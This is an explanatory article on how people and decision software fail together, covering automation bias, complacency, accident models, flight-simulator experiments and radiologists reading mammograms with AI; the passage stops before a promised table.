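# How people and software fail together in automated decisions

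## Decision systems made of people and software

In an automated decision, software applies a rule or a statistical model to data and produces a verdict, a score or a recommendation, for example to refuse a claim, recall a patient or apply the brakes. In many workplaces, a person then checks the output or acts on it, and an employer decides how much time that person has, what they can see and what they are responsible for. Researchers study these systems in two fields, human factors, which covers how people work with equipment of all kinds, and human–computer interaction, which covers how they work with software. Both fields examine how often the whole system gets the answer wrong, which can be much more or much less often than the software does.

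Suppose a policyholder claims £1,800 for a burst pipe. The insurer's software compares the claim with past ones, gives it a high fraud score and recommends refusal. A reviewer opens the file, sees the score, skims a summary and confirms the refusal. If the claim was honest, at least six parts of the system may have contributed to the error. The data may contain the same claim twice, because a clerk entered it again after a computer crash. The model, or a hand-written rule in its place, may treat two claims in one month as a sign of fraud. The interface may show the score in red and the duplicate entry two screens away. The reviewer may have seen two hundred correct scores in a row. The workload may leave three minutes for each file. The organisation may count closed files and never review refused ones. None of these is outrageous on its own, and changing almost any one of them might have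 prevented the refusal.

### The socio-technical idea

A socio-technical system is people, software, rules and organisation considered as one system, because they produce its results together. *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (Trist, 1981) traces the idea to coal-mining research at the Tavistock Institute, a London centre for research on groups and organisations. In 1949, productivity in Britain's newly nationalised mines was not keeping pace with mechanisation, absenteeism averaged 20%, and men were leaving for the factories. Ken Bamforth, a research fellow and former miner, returned to his old colliery in South Yorkshire and found small groups working a new seam, swapping roles and shifts and largely supervising themselves. They had low absenteeism, few accidents and high productivity. In the conventional parts of the same pit, mechanised "longwall" working had put the miners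 into large units, given each man a single task and left all coordination to supervisors.

In 1951, Trist and Bamforth published a study of how longwall mining had affected the older work groups. IEEE's *Sociotechnical systems* treats that paper as the founding text of the field, and *Socio-technical approach*, a later study of Durham pits by Trist, Higgin and colleagues, also traces the approach to it. The design principle that followed, joint optimisation, is that engineers should design the work and the equipment together, rather than install the equipment and let people adapt, as was usual.

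The original case is limited evidence. Trist was telling his own story thirty years later, and the successful seam differed from the rest of the pit in its roof control as well as its teams, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the teams. The case does support the more modest claim that a description of the machinery was not enough to predict what a mine would produce. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about AI advice. It divides the system into the AI, the user, their interaction and the surrounding environment, and argues that a change in any of these can alter how far people follow the advice.

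### Names for the errors

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated cue instead of checking other available information. It leads to two kinds of mistake, which psychologists first distinguished using flight simulators. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the software did not flag it. For example, the software passes a forged invoice, and the reviewer, seeing no warning, passes it too. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong recommendation even though other available information contradicts it. For example, a reviewer follows the software's recommendation to refuse a burst-pipe claim, even though a plumber's report in the file supports the claim.

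Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants, typically while busy with other tasks. It overlaps with automation bias, and some researchers would merge the two. The difference is roughly one of attention. A complacent reviewer never opens a plumber's report that contradicts the system's score, while automation bias also covers a reviewer who reads the report and discounts it because of the score. One missed error doesn't prove complacency, because someone who inspects one output in fifty from a system that errs once in ten thousand may be spending their time sensibly and will still miss an error sooner or later. To show complacency, a researcher has to say how much checking would have been worth the effort.

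Other terms describe how people act on automated advice, whatever their reasons. Over-reliance is accepting advice that is wrong, under-reliance is rejecting advice that is right, and appropriate reliance is accepting the right advice and rejecting the wrong. Eckhardt and colleagues distinguish reliance, which an observer can see, from trust, which is an attitude. A judge may distrust a risk score and still base a sentence on it, because there is no alternative or to share the responsibility. Eckhardt and colleagues also cite earlier terms from Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 called over-reliance "misuse" and neglect of an aid "disuse", and used "abuse" for designers and managers automating a function without properly considering the effect on human performance.

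The plainest way to measure reliance is to show people outputs that the experimenter knows to be right or wrong and count how often they go along. This count has a flaw. A reviewer who would have made the same mistake unaided goes down as over-relying. Some researchers therefore record the person's own judgement before they show the advice. Over-reliance then means switching from a right answer to a wrong one after wrong advice, and under-reliance means sticking to a wrong answer in the face of right advice. For numerical judgements they compute the weight of advice:

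(final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

A reviewer who values the water damage at £1,000, sees the software's estimate of £2,000 and settles on £1,500 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The two methods can produce different findings about the same people, and the stricter one is hard to apply outside the laboratory because there is no initial judgement to record when the screen shows the score first.

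### What automation leaves to people

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives an influential explanation of why trained people let wrong outputs through, and it does not depend on laziness or misplaced trust. The paper covers process plants such as chemical works and power stations, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge starts with a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection that has been given little thought. These tasks are mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.

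Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with few adjustments and the output settles smoothly, while a beginner overshoots, corrects and makes the output oscillate. An expert who has spent a long time only watching may perform like a beginner again. Operators usually have to take over when something is wrong with the plant, which requires more skill than ordinary running. Their knowledge of the process fades too, because people readily recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

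Even a skilled operator needs to know what is happening now. Operators who controlled a process manually would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must respond to a sudden alarm doesn't have that time and has to act on minimal information.

People who have been supervising automation perform worse when they take back the task than people who were doing it all along. Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Lost skill and lost awareness both contribute to it, and they need different remedies. Practice can restore a pilot's skill, but it cannot make the pilot aware of what the aircraft has been doing for the past ten minutes.

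Operators must also monitor the automated system. Bainbridge drew on Mackworth's vigilance studies, published in 1950, to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can take over the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A deeper problem is that the company installed the computer because it makes decisions faster or better than the operator, so the operator cannot check each decision as it is made. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, using the same judgement that the designer had thought inadequate. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. She also concluded, contrary to the usual sales argument for automation,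 that the most successful systems, which hardly ever need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

She suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulators. She also recommended building automatic systems that fail obviously. Where a person must check the computer's decisions in detail, she suggested that the computer use methods and a pace the person can follow, even if this is less efficient. She advised against artificially raising the failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system.

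She had also seen under-reliance. At one automated plant, managers had to be present on the night shift or the operators switched the process to manual. She describes a study by Ephrath in which computer aid made performance worse, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload. She also quotes Sinaiko's observation that people left the computer to do most of the assigning when loads were light and overrode it much more often when loads were heavy, which doesn't fit well with the idea that busy people always defer.

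Bainbridge's paper argues from scattered studies, including one by Ephrath that she knew from a conference talk, and contains no experiment of its own. Its half-hour limit on watching a quiet display does not apply directly to office work such as claims review, where the reviewer opens a new file every few minutes. Its point about practice does seem to apply. A reviewer who mostly confirms recommendations gets little practice in assessing claims from scratch, but needs that skill when a recommendation is wrong.

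### When a review helps and when it harms

A little arithmetic shows how much depends on the reviewer. Let e be the share of cases in which the software errs. Let m, the wrong-acceptance rate, be the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer lets through. Let f, the wrong-override rate, be the share of correct outputs that the reviewer changes to something wrong. The joint error rate of software and reviewer is

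e·m + (1 − e)·f

The first term covers software errors that survive the review, and the second covers errors that the review adds. Over-reliance raises m and under-reliance raises f. The formula assumes that overriding a wrong output yields the right answer. This is always true for a yes-or-no decision, but it may not be for a sum of money or a diagnosis. If a reviewer replaces a wrong £2,000 with an equally wrong £900, for example, the true joint rate is higher than the formula gives.

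Take 10,000 claims, software that errs on 5% of them and a reviewer who spoils 2% of the correct outputs. The software gets 500 claims wrong and 9,500 right, and the reviewer turns 190 of the right ones into errors. The total then depends on m:

| Wrong outputs let through (m) | Software errors that survive | Errors the reviewer adds | Joint error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 190 | 1.9% |
| 40% | 200 | 190 | 3.9% |
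| 62% | 310 | 190 | 5.0% |
| 80% | 400 | 190 | 5.9% |

Without a reviewer, the error rate would be 5%. At m = 40%, the review removes about a fifth of the errors. At m = 62%, it doesn't change the error rate, and above that it makes the insurer's decisions worse. In general, a review reduces errors only if it catches more errors, e·(1 − m), than it adds, (1 − e)·f.

Better software makes this condition harder to meet. If the software's error rate falls to 1% while the reviewer still spoils 2% of correct outputs, then in 10,000 claims the software makes 100 errors and the reviewer adds 198. The review adds more errors than it removes, even if the reviewer catches all 100 software errors. A sensible reviewer of such a system would seldom intervene, and relying heavily on the software would be reasonable. But the formula counts all errors equally. If wrongly refusing an honest claim does far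 more damage than paying a doubtful one, a review that increases the total number of errors could still be worthwhile, provided it replaces wrongful refusals with doubtful payments.

Engineers tend to put m too low when they treat the reviewer as an independent check. If tests show that reviewers working alone misjudge about 10% of claims and the software misjudges 5%, they conclude that both will be wrong on 10% of 5%, or 0.5%, of claims. This ignores f and assumes that reviewers do no worse than usual on the claims the software gets wrong, even though both often rely on the same misleading file. Suppose reviewers err on 10% of ordinary claims and 70% of claims with misleading paperwork, and such paperwork causes half of the software's errors. Then m is already 40%, before any reviewer has deferred to a score. If misleading files are rare, a test on a random sample of claims would still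 show an error rate only a little above 10%, so the engineer would not notice the problem.

Reviewers also defer to the software. In the test they judged the claims without seeing a recommendation, but at work they first see one from a system that has been right nineteen times out of twenty. They also get less practice at assessing claims unaided, for the reasons Bainbridge gave. Reviewers might catch more errors if the software went wrong where people find the answer obvious. This does happen with current AI. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes leading systems that excel at some difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones. But reviewers still have to look at an output to catch an obvious error, and such uneven performance gives them few hints about which outputs to check.

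Engineers have met the same problem in systems made only of hardware and software. Leveson (2004), in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, cites a NASA experimental aircraft that carried two versions of its control software so that one could cover for errors in the other. Every software problem found in flight testing came from the extra system that managed the two versions, while the much simpler control software worked perfectly. An added check has its own errors, which f represents.

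### The last mistake and the conditions behind it

When the policyholder with the burst pipe complains about the refusal, an investigator can take either of two approaches that Reason (2000) distinguished in *Human error*. In the person approach, the investigator looks for the individual who erred, in this case the reviewer who clicked "confirm", and attributes the error to forgetfulness, inattention or moral weakness. In the system approach, the investigator examines the conditions in which people work and tries to build defences that prevent errors or soften their effects.

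Reason pictured these defences as slices of Swiss cheese. Each layer (the software, the reviewer, a second signature, an appeal) has holes, and harm results when the holes momentarily line up. Some holes are active failures, which are slips and rule violations by front-line staff. Others are latent conditions that designers and managers created earlier, such as a confusing screen or too few staff. Reason held that nearly all adverse events combine the two.

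The arithmetic above shows a weakness in this picture, which is that it treats the failures of different layers as independent. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes holes that open and close at random and line up by chance. If that were so, an engineer could multiply the layers' failure rates and correctly conclude that all of them would very rarely fail together. In the claims office, however, a failure in one layer makes a failure in the next more likely, because the wrong score is part of the reason the reviewer does not look. Reason's latent conditions allow for this, since one decision to cut staff can weaken several layers at once, but the image of randomly moving holes hides it. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* classes Reason's model among those that treat an accident as a chain of events, and warns that a model's assumptions shape what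 an investigation finds.

Leveson, an engineer at MIT, objected to chains of events as such, and her best example is the crash of an American Airlines Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The pilot asked for clearance to approach by way of a radio beacon called Rozo and then typed R into the flight management system, which steers the aircraft along a programmed route. R called up a different beacon, Romeo, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains. Nobody disputes these events. Leveson found seven explanations of the step from one to the other:

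- the captain entered the waypoint without the usual check by the other pilot;
- the pilot changed course without verifying the effect on the flight path;
- the printed chart identified Rozo as R, while the computer required the full name;
- the computer gave no warning that the first beacon on its list was not the nearest;
- the airline had not prepared its crews for duplicate identifiers;
- the supplier of charts and databases had not told airlines how the two differed;
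- no single international standard governed such databases.

Each explanation on the list accounts for the whole sequence. The first is enough for an investigator who wants someone to blame, but preventing a repeat requires all of them. Leveson applied the same reasoning to the common finding that operator error causes 70–80% of accidents. That figure may reflect where investigators stop as much as how people perform, because workers routinely depart from written procedures to finish the job on time, which makes it easy to find somebody who broke a rule after an accident.

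Some accidents happen without any component failing. Leveson describes a chemical reactor in England whose programmers had been told that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the computer should leave every control as it was and sound an alarm. Catalyst had just been added to the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water, when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It sounded the alarm and kept the flow at its low rate. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the atmosphere. Every component had worked as specified, so more reliable components would not have prevented the accident.

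Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. A system is safe as long as the necessary constraints on its behaviour are enforced at every level, from the machine to the regulator, and enforcement depends on feedback about whether the constraints hold. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) restates this view for today's computer-intensive plants. It argues that most safety engineering tools are 50 to 70 years old and rest on assumptions about causes that are no longer complete. In the claims office, one constraint might be that nobody refuses a claim because of a faulty record. A reviewer can enforce it only with the record in view and time to read it. Managers can enforce it only if they re-examine a sample of confirmed refusals, because there is no other way to learn m. If they track only closed files, m can climb from 40% to 80% while their figures improve. Leveson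 would expect m to climb, because people under pressure for output tend to gradually drop checks that seem to waste time.

Under the system approach, responsibility spread over seven causes may end up with nobody. A reviewer who had the time and the evidence but did not look has still done something wrong. The opposite danger is blaming a person for the failure of a system they barely controlled. Madeleine Clare Elish called a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Investigators can use Leveson's model to find what to repair, but it does not settle who should be held responsible.

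Binding the reviewer more tightly with procedures is not necessarily the cure either. Reason observed that organisations with unusually few accidents regard human variability as something to harness, and *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that few of the field's standard remedies would work without it. Every wrong override and every caught error depends on the reviewer's freedom to depart from the software, so a manager who forbids departures will reduce f in the formula to zero but raise m to 100%.

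## The flight-simulator experiments that identified automation bias

In the 1990s two psychologists, Linda Skitka at the University of Illinois at Chicago and Kathleen Mosier at NASA's Ames Research Center in California, ran a series of simulator experiments on how people handle an automated aid's mistakes. They called what they found automation bias. Mackworth's vigilance studies had already shown that people miss things on quiet displays, so people who missed a problem while using an aid in the early experiments might have missed it without one. Skitka's final report to NASA on the project, *Automation*, describes an experiment that tested this by giving two groups the same events but only one group an aid.

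Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes on a desktop computer. Their most demanding job was to use a joystick to keep a drifting circle centred on a symbol of their own aircraft. They also watched a map and a set of gauges. When the aircraft passed a red or blue marker on the map, they had to press the button of that colour. When a gauge entered its red zone, they had to press that gauge's button, or a reset button if three gauges went red together. If a student didn't respond within ten seconds, the gauge returned to normal and the event counted as missed. There were 100 events in all.

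Half the students had an automated monitoring aid in a corner of the screen, which announced events and gave instructions on what to press. It gave no alert at six events, and at another six it gave an instruction that contradicted the gauges or the map. The researchers had warned these students that the aid could fail in both ways and told them that the gauges and map were always right. An omission error counted only if the student pressed nothing, because even a wrong button showed that the student had noticed something. A commission error meant following the wrong instruction.

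### Gains and losses from the aid

Students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events on average, and students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. The aided students also obeyed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Only one of them resisted all six, and 23% obeyed every one. Yet the aided group did better overall:

| Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it | Difference |
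|---|---|---|---|
| 88 ordinary events | 83.03 | 71.85 | +11.2 |
| 6 events the aid did not announce | 3.56 | 5.82 | −2.3 |
| 6 events with a wrong instruction | 2.08 | about 6 | −3.9 |
| All 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 | +5.0 |

Skitka gives no score for the unaided group on those six events, so the "about 6" is inferred by subtracting the other two rows from the total. It probably makes the unaided students look better than they were. In a follow-up experiment, some of the wrong instructions reported a red gauge when every gauge was normal. If the same was true here, a student without the aid would have been right on those events by doing nothing. The lenient scoring of omissions may also partly explain why the unaided group got 97% of the unannounced events right but only 82% of the ordinary ones.

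A student who only followed the aid would have scored 88, almost the same as the aided group's average. The aided students did not simply obey it, though. They corrected between five and six of its twelve faults but got about five of the 88 events on which it was correct wrong. In the terms of the joint error formula, m was about 53% and f nearly 6%, so their review fixed only slightly more errors than it introduced. If they had done as well as the unaided group on the twelve faults and kept their own gains on the other events, they would have scored nearly 95. By that estimate, automation bias lost them about six events in a hundred, slightly more than the aid's whole net benefit.

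Readers of the published versions could easily miss the aid's benefit. In the abstract of the journal article on the experiment, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick stress that participants without the aid outperformed those with it. The figures in the NASA report show that they did so on the twelve events where the aid failed, but not across all hundred events. The trade publication Aviation Today reported the two error rates as a warning about cockpit design and left out the ordinary events.

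The NASA report's discussion also misstates the aided students' accuracy on the six unannounced events as 65%. They missed 2.44 of the six on average, which is an accuracy of 59%. The 65% appears to be the commission error rate, since 3.92 errors out of six is 65%. Aviation Today reports it as that rate, alongside a 41% rate of missed events.

### Students who doubted the aid and still followed it

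The students followed about two in three of the aid's wrong instructions, even though they knew that the gauges were perfect. An exaggerated idea of the aid's reliability cannot explain this, because they thought it less reliable than it was. After the flights, the researchers asked them how often the aid had failed. It had announced 94% of events and been right in 94% of its instructions, but the students' average estimates were 81% and 82%, respectively.

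Students who thought the aid failed more often tended to make fewer errors. Their estimates of the share of wrong instructions had a correlation of −0.35 with omission errors and −0.44 with commission errors. The NASA report describes this relation backwards. It says that the students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, and calls the picture "somewhat contradictory". But the students had estimated how often the aid failed, so the negative correlations are not contradictory. It is less clear whether doubting the aid led students to make fewer errors. They gave their estimates afterwards, and anyone who had checked the gauges often would have caught more of the aid's faults and so remembered more of them.

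The strongest correlation in the table, 0.66, is between commission errors and agreeing that the aid let the student "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map. With only 39 students, this is only suggestive, but it fits one explanation that Aviation Today reported from the researchers, that people make less effort when they share a task, even with a computer. The other explanations were that people like mental short cuts and that they tend to treat the computer as an authority. Philosophers are still working through these explanations. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) discusses a cognitive-heuristic account, which treats the bias as a mental short cut, and an overtrust account. The students' low opinion of the aid fits the short-cut account better, at least if trust means believing that the aid is usually right.

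### Failing to look or failing to believe

A student who obeys a wrong instruction may never have looked at the gauges, or may have looked and believed the computer instead. To find out which was more likely, Skitka gave 70 other students a written scenario in which nobody could overlook the gauges. The students had to imagine hearing a bang and smelling smoke while flying a twin-engined airliner. The computer reported a fire in engine 1, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Each student chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, which varied the stated reliability of the computer, the stated reliability of the gauges and the distance to the nearest airport.

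The students' average choice was 0.01, on a scale where +1 meant siding with the computer and −1 meant siding with the gauges. When either source was more reliable, the great majority followed it. When the two were equally reliable, the students split about evenly. Skitka concluded that people made commission errors in the simulator because they didn't check the gauges, not because they discounted them. She found this encouraging because it is much easier to make a gauge more conspicuous than to change how people weigh evidence.

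The students in the simulator might also have been showing a preference for action, because the aid nearly always told them to do something while the gauges often implied that they should do nothing. Two more scenarios, with 69 and 61 students, therefore compared a source that called for action with one that did not. In one, the question was whether to stop a car with a possible engine fault, and in the other, whether to shut down a nuclear reactor. Again there was no general preference for the computer, but people did lean towards whichever source called for action. In the reactor scenario, the average was 0.36 towards the computer when the computer called for a shutdown, and 0.38 towards the gauges when the gauges did. The lean was stronger when failing to act might release radioactivity. In the car scenario, it appeared only when the driver was in a safe neighbourhood and could stop without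 danger. A preference for action may therefore explain some of the apparent deference to the machine in the simulator.

The scenarios are indirect evidence about the simulator, however. Students who read them were given both readings and told exactly how far to trust each, which doesn't happen in a cockpit. Their answers show that students can weigh the two sources sensibly when they have no other tasks. Nobody recorded where the students in the simulator were looking.

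### A second person, a prompt and a warning

If the problem is that people fail to check the aid, some simple remedies might help, and Skitka tested three of them on 144 students in the same simulator. Forty-eight flew alone and the other 96 flew in pairs. Half the crews saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid. During training, some students learned that they could check the aid against the instruments, and others that they must. The rest were told to check everything and also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them.

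Neither the second person nor the prompt made a detectable difference to either kind of error. Telling students that they must verify did not help significantly either. Only the lesson about the errors had an effect, and only on commission errors, which averaged 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 among students with the ordinary training. Omission errors stayed at about 1.85 out of six in every condition. *Automation bias and errors* (2000), the journal version of the study, reports the same pattern.

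The result for pairs is the most surprising, because a second person is such a common safeguard. If each member of a pair had missed 31% of the unannounced events independently, both would have missed the same event less than 10% of the time, and the pairs' omissions would have fallen to about 0.6 of six, but they didn't. One reason may be that the co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to do, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. Another may be social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group. Skitka cites an earlier experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people had to spot brief flashes on a screen, and groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone. The flight-simulator experiment doesn't show that a second person is useless, because a comparison of 48 pairs with 48 individuals could have missed a modest benefit.

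The lesson may have worked for one error and not the other because an instruction from the aid can remind a student of the lesson and prompt a glance at the gauge. When the aid gives no instruction, the student has to keep checking the instruments without a reminder.

Professional pilots, who had far more experience than students with an hour or two of practice, also made errors with automation. In simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, they saw a false engine-fire message from the aircraft's alerting system. The researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other indicators of a fire. According to Aviation Today, virtually all of them shut down the engine, although they wrote in a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without other signs, leaving the engine running would be safer. When pilots explained their decisions,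 they also tended to remember expected cues that had never appeared, which is a problem for accident investigators, who rely on crews' memories. The false-fire test had no comparison group without the automation, but Aviation Today also describes a separate experiment that did. In that experiment, 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose equipment sensed the state of the aircraft automatically.

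The researchers had more success with accountability, meaning in these experiments that people expected to justify what they did. In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (1996), Burdick, Skitka and colleagues found less of the bias among people who felt accountable. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made some students answerable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions, and these students made fewer omission and commission errors. They also qualified the earlier conclusion about why people err. They still attributed omissions to reduced vigilance, but they attributed commission errors partly to neglect of the other information and partly to a belief that the aid's judgement was superior.

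Accountability worked less well on pilots, making no significant difference when the researchers imposed it in the simulator. Pilots who said they felt accountable anyway were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to err, but this came from a post hoc analysis and may mean only that careful pilots tend both to feel accountable and to check the automation. Perhaps a researcher's request adds little for people who are already responsible for their passengers' lives. A later experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, tested accountability with a much less reliable aid. In it, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the 60% aid made more identification errors than those with the 80% aid, but this difference disappeared when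 the researchers made them accountable.

### Attention as the common cause

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), the human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey tried to connect these findings with separate research on complacency. In the complacency experiments, people typically steered or managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engines, and the researchers counted how many of the system's failures they caught. People caught fewer when they had other tasks to do, and the problem largely went away when monitoring was their only task. Parasuraman and Manzey took this as a sign that the problem came from how people divide their attention, and argued that automation bias has much the same cause.

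In their model, a reliable, consistent aid and a person's general attitude to technology together make the person ready to rely on the aid. If the person is also busy, they shift attention from the raw information to their other tasks. This does no harm while the aid is right. Each uneventful hour strengthens the person's belief that checking is unnecessary, so they check even less, a loop that the two authors called learned carelessness. When the aid fails, the person makes an omission error if it fails silently and a commission error if it gives bad advice. A person who notices a failure resumes some of the checking.

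The model also covers people who check and still get it wrong. Some participants in Manzey's laboratory opened every reading they needed and still followed the aid, although all the readings contradicted it. They may have discounted what they read, or they may have looked at a number without taking it in, as a driver can look straight at a cyclist and still pull out. Requiring reviewers to open the file would not prevent this, nor would logging which screens they opened.

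Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that the bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. The last point is too strong if it means that training does nothing. The lesson about errors reduced commission errors among Skitka's students by about a third, though they still followed more than two of every six wrong instructions. The model is hard to test because it names so many influences (reliability, workload, personality, past failures) that it can accommodate most results after they are known.

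### When relying on the aid is reasonable

Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how operators watch instruments, objected to the way researchers inferred complacency from missed events. A person with several things to watch can look at only one at a time, so there is a best rate for looking at each, which depends on how often it goes wrong, how serious a miss would be and what else needs attention. Moray would call people complacent only if they looked less often than this calculated rate. Looking more often is also a mistake, which he called scepticism.

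In the insurance reviewer's case, suppose a wrong recommendation costs £1,800, a check always exposes it, and each check takes £20 worth of time. If 5% of recommendations are wrong, a check prevents an average loss of £90, well above its cost. If 0.5% are wrong, it prevents an average loss of only £9, so a reviewer who never checks is behaving sensibly even though every error gets through.

The students' omissions were not necessarily negligent. Without the aid, something needed a response about every 40 seconds. With it, an event that the aid failed to announce came about once every eleven minutes, so the students had much less to gain from watching the gauges. They could also have checked the gauges regularly while steering and still produced the omission rate that the researchers found. A red gauge stayed red for ten seconds, so a student who glanced at it every 17 seconds would have missed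 about 41% of unannounced gauge events.

The commission errors are harder to excuse this way. Each instruction from the aid showed the student exactly where to look, about one in sixteen was wrong, and a glance would have shown whether it was right. If the students had been saving their attention for something more useful, we would also expect them to have steered better than the unaided group. They did not, and they reported just as much effort and difficulty. But the NASA report mentions no payment or points that set the relative value of steering and checking gauges, and without that we can't tell how often the students should have looked.

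Bahner, Hüper and Manzey took up Moray's challenge in *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008) by measuring how much people checked. Their 24 participants supervised a simulated life-support system in which an aid diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. To verify a diagnosis, participants had to call up the system's readings, so the researchers could compare the readings they looked at with those needed for a full verification. Participants generally looked at too few. When the aid eventually gave a false diagnosis, those who followed it tended to have checked little, though some people who had checked too little still avoided the error.

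Half the participants had seen the aid make a few wrong diagnoses during training, while the others had only heard that it could be wrong. Those who had seen it fail checked significantly more afterwards, though still not always enough. Showing people failures in training is safer than making an aid fail more often at work, which Bainbridge had advised against, because failures in training do no damage.

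The experiment answers half of Moray's objection, because it records what people looked at instead of guessing and ties poor checking to following bad advice. But the researchers measured participants against a complete check of every diagnosis, while Moray's standard was the amount of checking worth the effort. Someone who looks at four out of five readings hasn't made a complete check but may have checked enough by Moray's standard. To settle that, the researchers would have had to weigh the participants' time against the harm of a wrong repair.

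## Radiologists reading mammograms with AI

Most of the experiments described so far tested students on simulators, with aids that the researchers had programmed to fail at set points. In breast screening, researchers have tested professional readers with deliberately wrong advice and have also run a randomised trial with more than 100,000 women, so laboratory results can be compared with routine work.

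A screening mammogram is a breast X-ray of a woman who has no symptoms. Sweden regularly invites women aged 40 to 74 to have one. In many programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram independently and recall the woman for further tests if they agree that something looks suspicious. In a recent Swedish trial, standard reading found cancer in about five women in a thousand. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes readers interpreting hundreds of images a week, most of them without any sign of cancer. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* reports that several countries struggle to find enough breast radiologists for double reading. This shortage is a major argument for using software.

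Radiologists often record their judgement as a BI-RADS (Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System) category. In the simplest version, categories 1 and 2 mean normal or benign, 3 means probably benign but worth checking again after a short interval, and 4 and 5 mean suspicious enough for a biopsy. The category largely determines what happens to the woman next, although it is not a diagnosis. Radiologists often disagree about which category to assign, especially when it comes to category 3, as *Impact of artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening with mammography* points out.

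Software can mark suspicious regions on a mammogram, suggest a category or give the whole examination a risk score. A programme can use the score to send some mammograms to one radiologist and others to two, so that the software in effect replaces the second reader for low-scoring mammograms. Software can also act as an extra reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the software's result. If the software's score exceeded a threshold, the case went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This design prevented the two radiologists from deferring to the score during their initial readings, but the people at the consensus meeting could still defer to it.

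### Cancers that the software does not mark

Computer-aided detection, the first widely used software of this kind, marked regions that might contain cancer. In 2004, Eugenio Alberdi, Andrey Povyakalo and colleagues reported that readers who used it missed more of the cancers it had failed to mark than readers who saw the same films without it. These are omission errors, and the readers seem to have taken the lack of a mark as a sign that there was nothing to find. Povyakalo and colleagues later found that the software slightly helped weaker readers detect easy cancers but made the best readers worse at detecting difficult ones.

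Current AI can have the same effect. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eye movements of ten readers from the British screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers read 60 cases on their own and, six weeks later, read the same cases with Lunit, a commercial AI product. The researchers had chosen cases that were hard for the software. It missed 14 of the 40 cancers and raised a false alarm for 14 of the 20 women without cancer. Of the 14 cancers the software missed, the readers detected a median of 71% on their own and 39% with the software.

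However, the readers did better on the false alarms with the software, correctly clearing 39% of these women, up from 21%. If they had simply been following the software, they would have cleared fewer. Perhaps they had become less willing to recall anyone by the second round, which would explain both results. Everyone read without the software first, so the experiment can't separate the software's effect from the effect of the order.

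The eye-tracking data only partly explain the missed cancers. Readers made 0.44 fixations per second on these cases with the software and 0.47 without it, a small change compared with the 32-percentage-point drop in detection. Some readers may have looked directly at a cancer and dismissed it, as some participants in Manzey's laboratory did with readings that contradicted their aid.

In an earlier eye-tracking study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists detected cancer more accurately with AI. They also spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast, which is efficient when the software has marked the cancer but risky when the cancer is somewhere else. Jessie Gommers, who worked on the study, told AuntMinnie (*AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*) that her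 group was testing whether radiologists should see the AI's findings as soon as they open a case or only when they ask for them.

### Wrong suggestions

Software that suggests a category can also lead readers into commission errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The group sizes in the table come from a Radiological Society of North America press release, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The last column is an estimate that applies the two accuracy rates to the 28 correct and 12 wrong suggestions.

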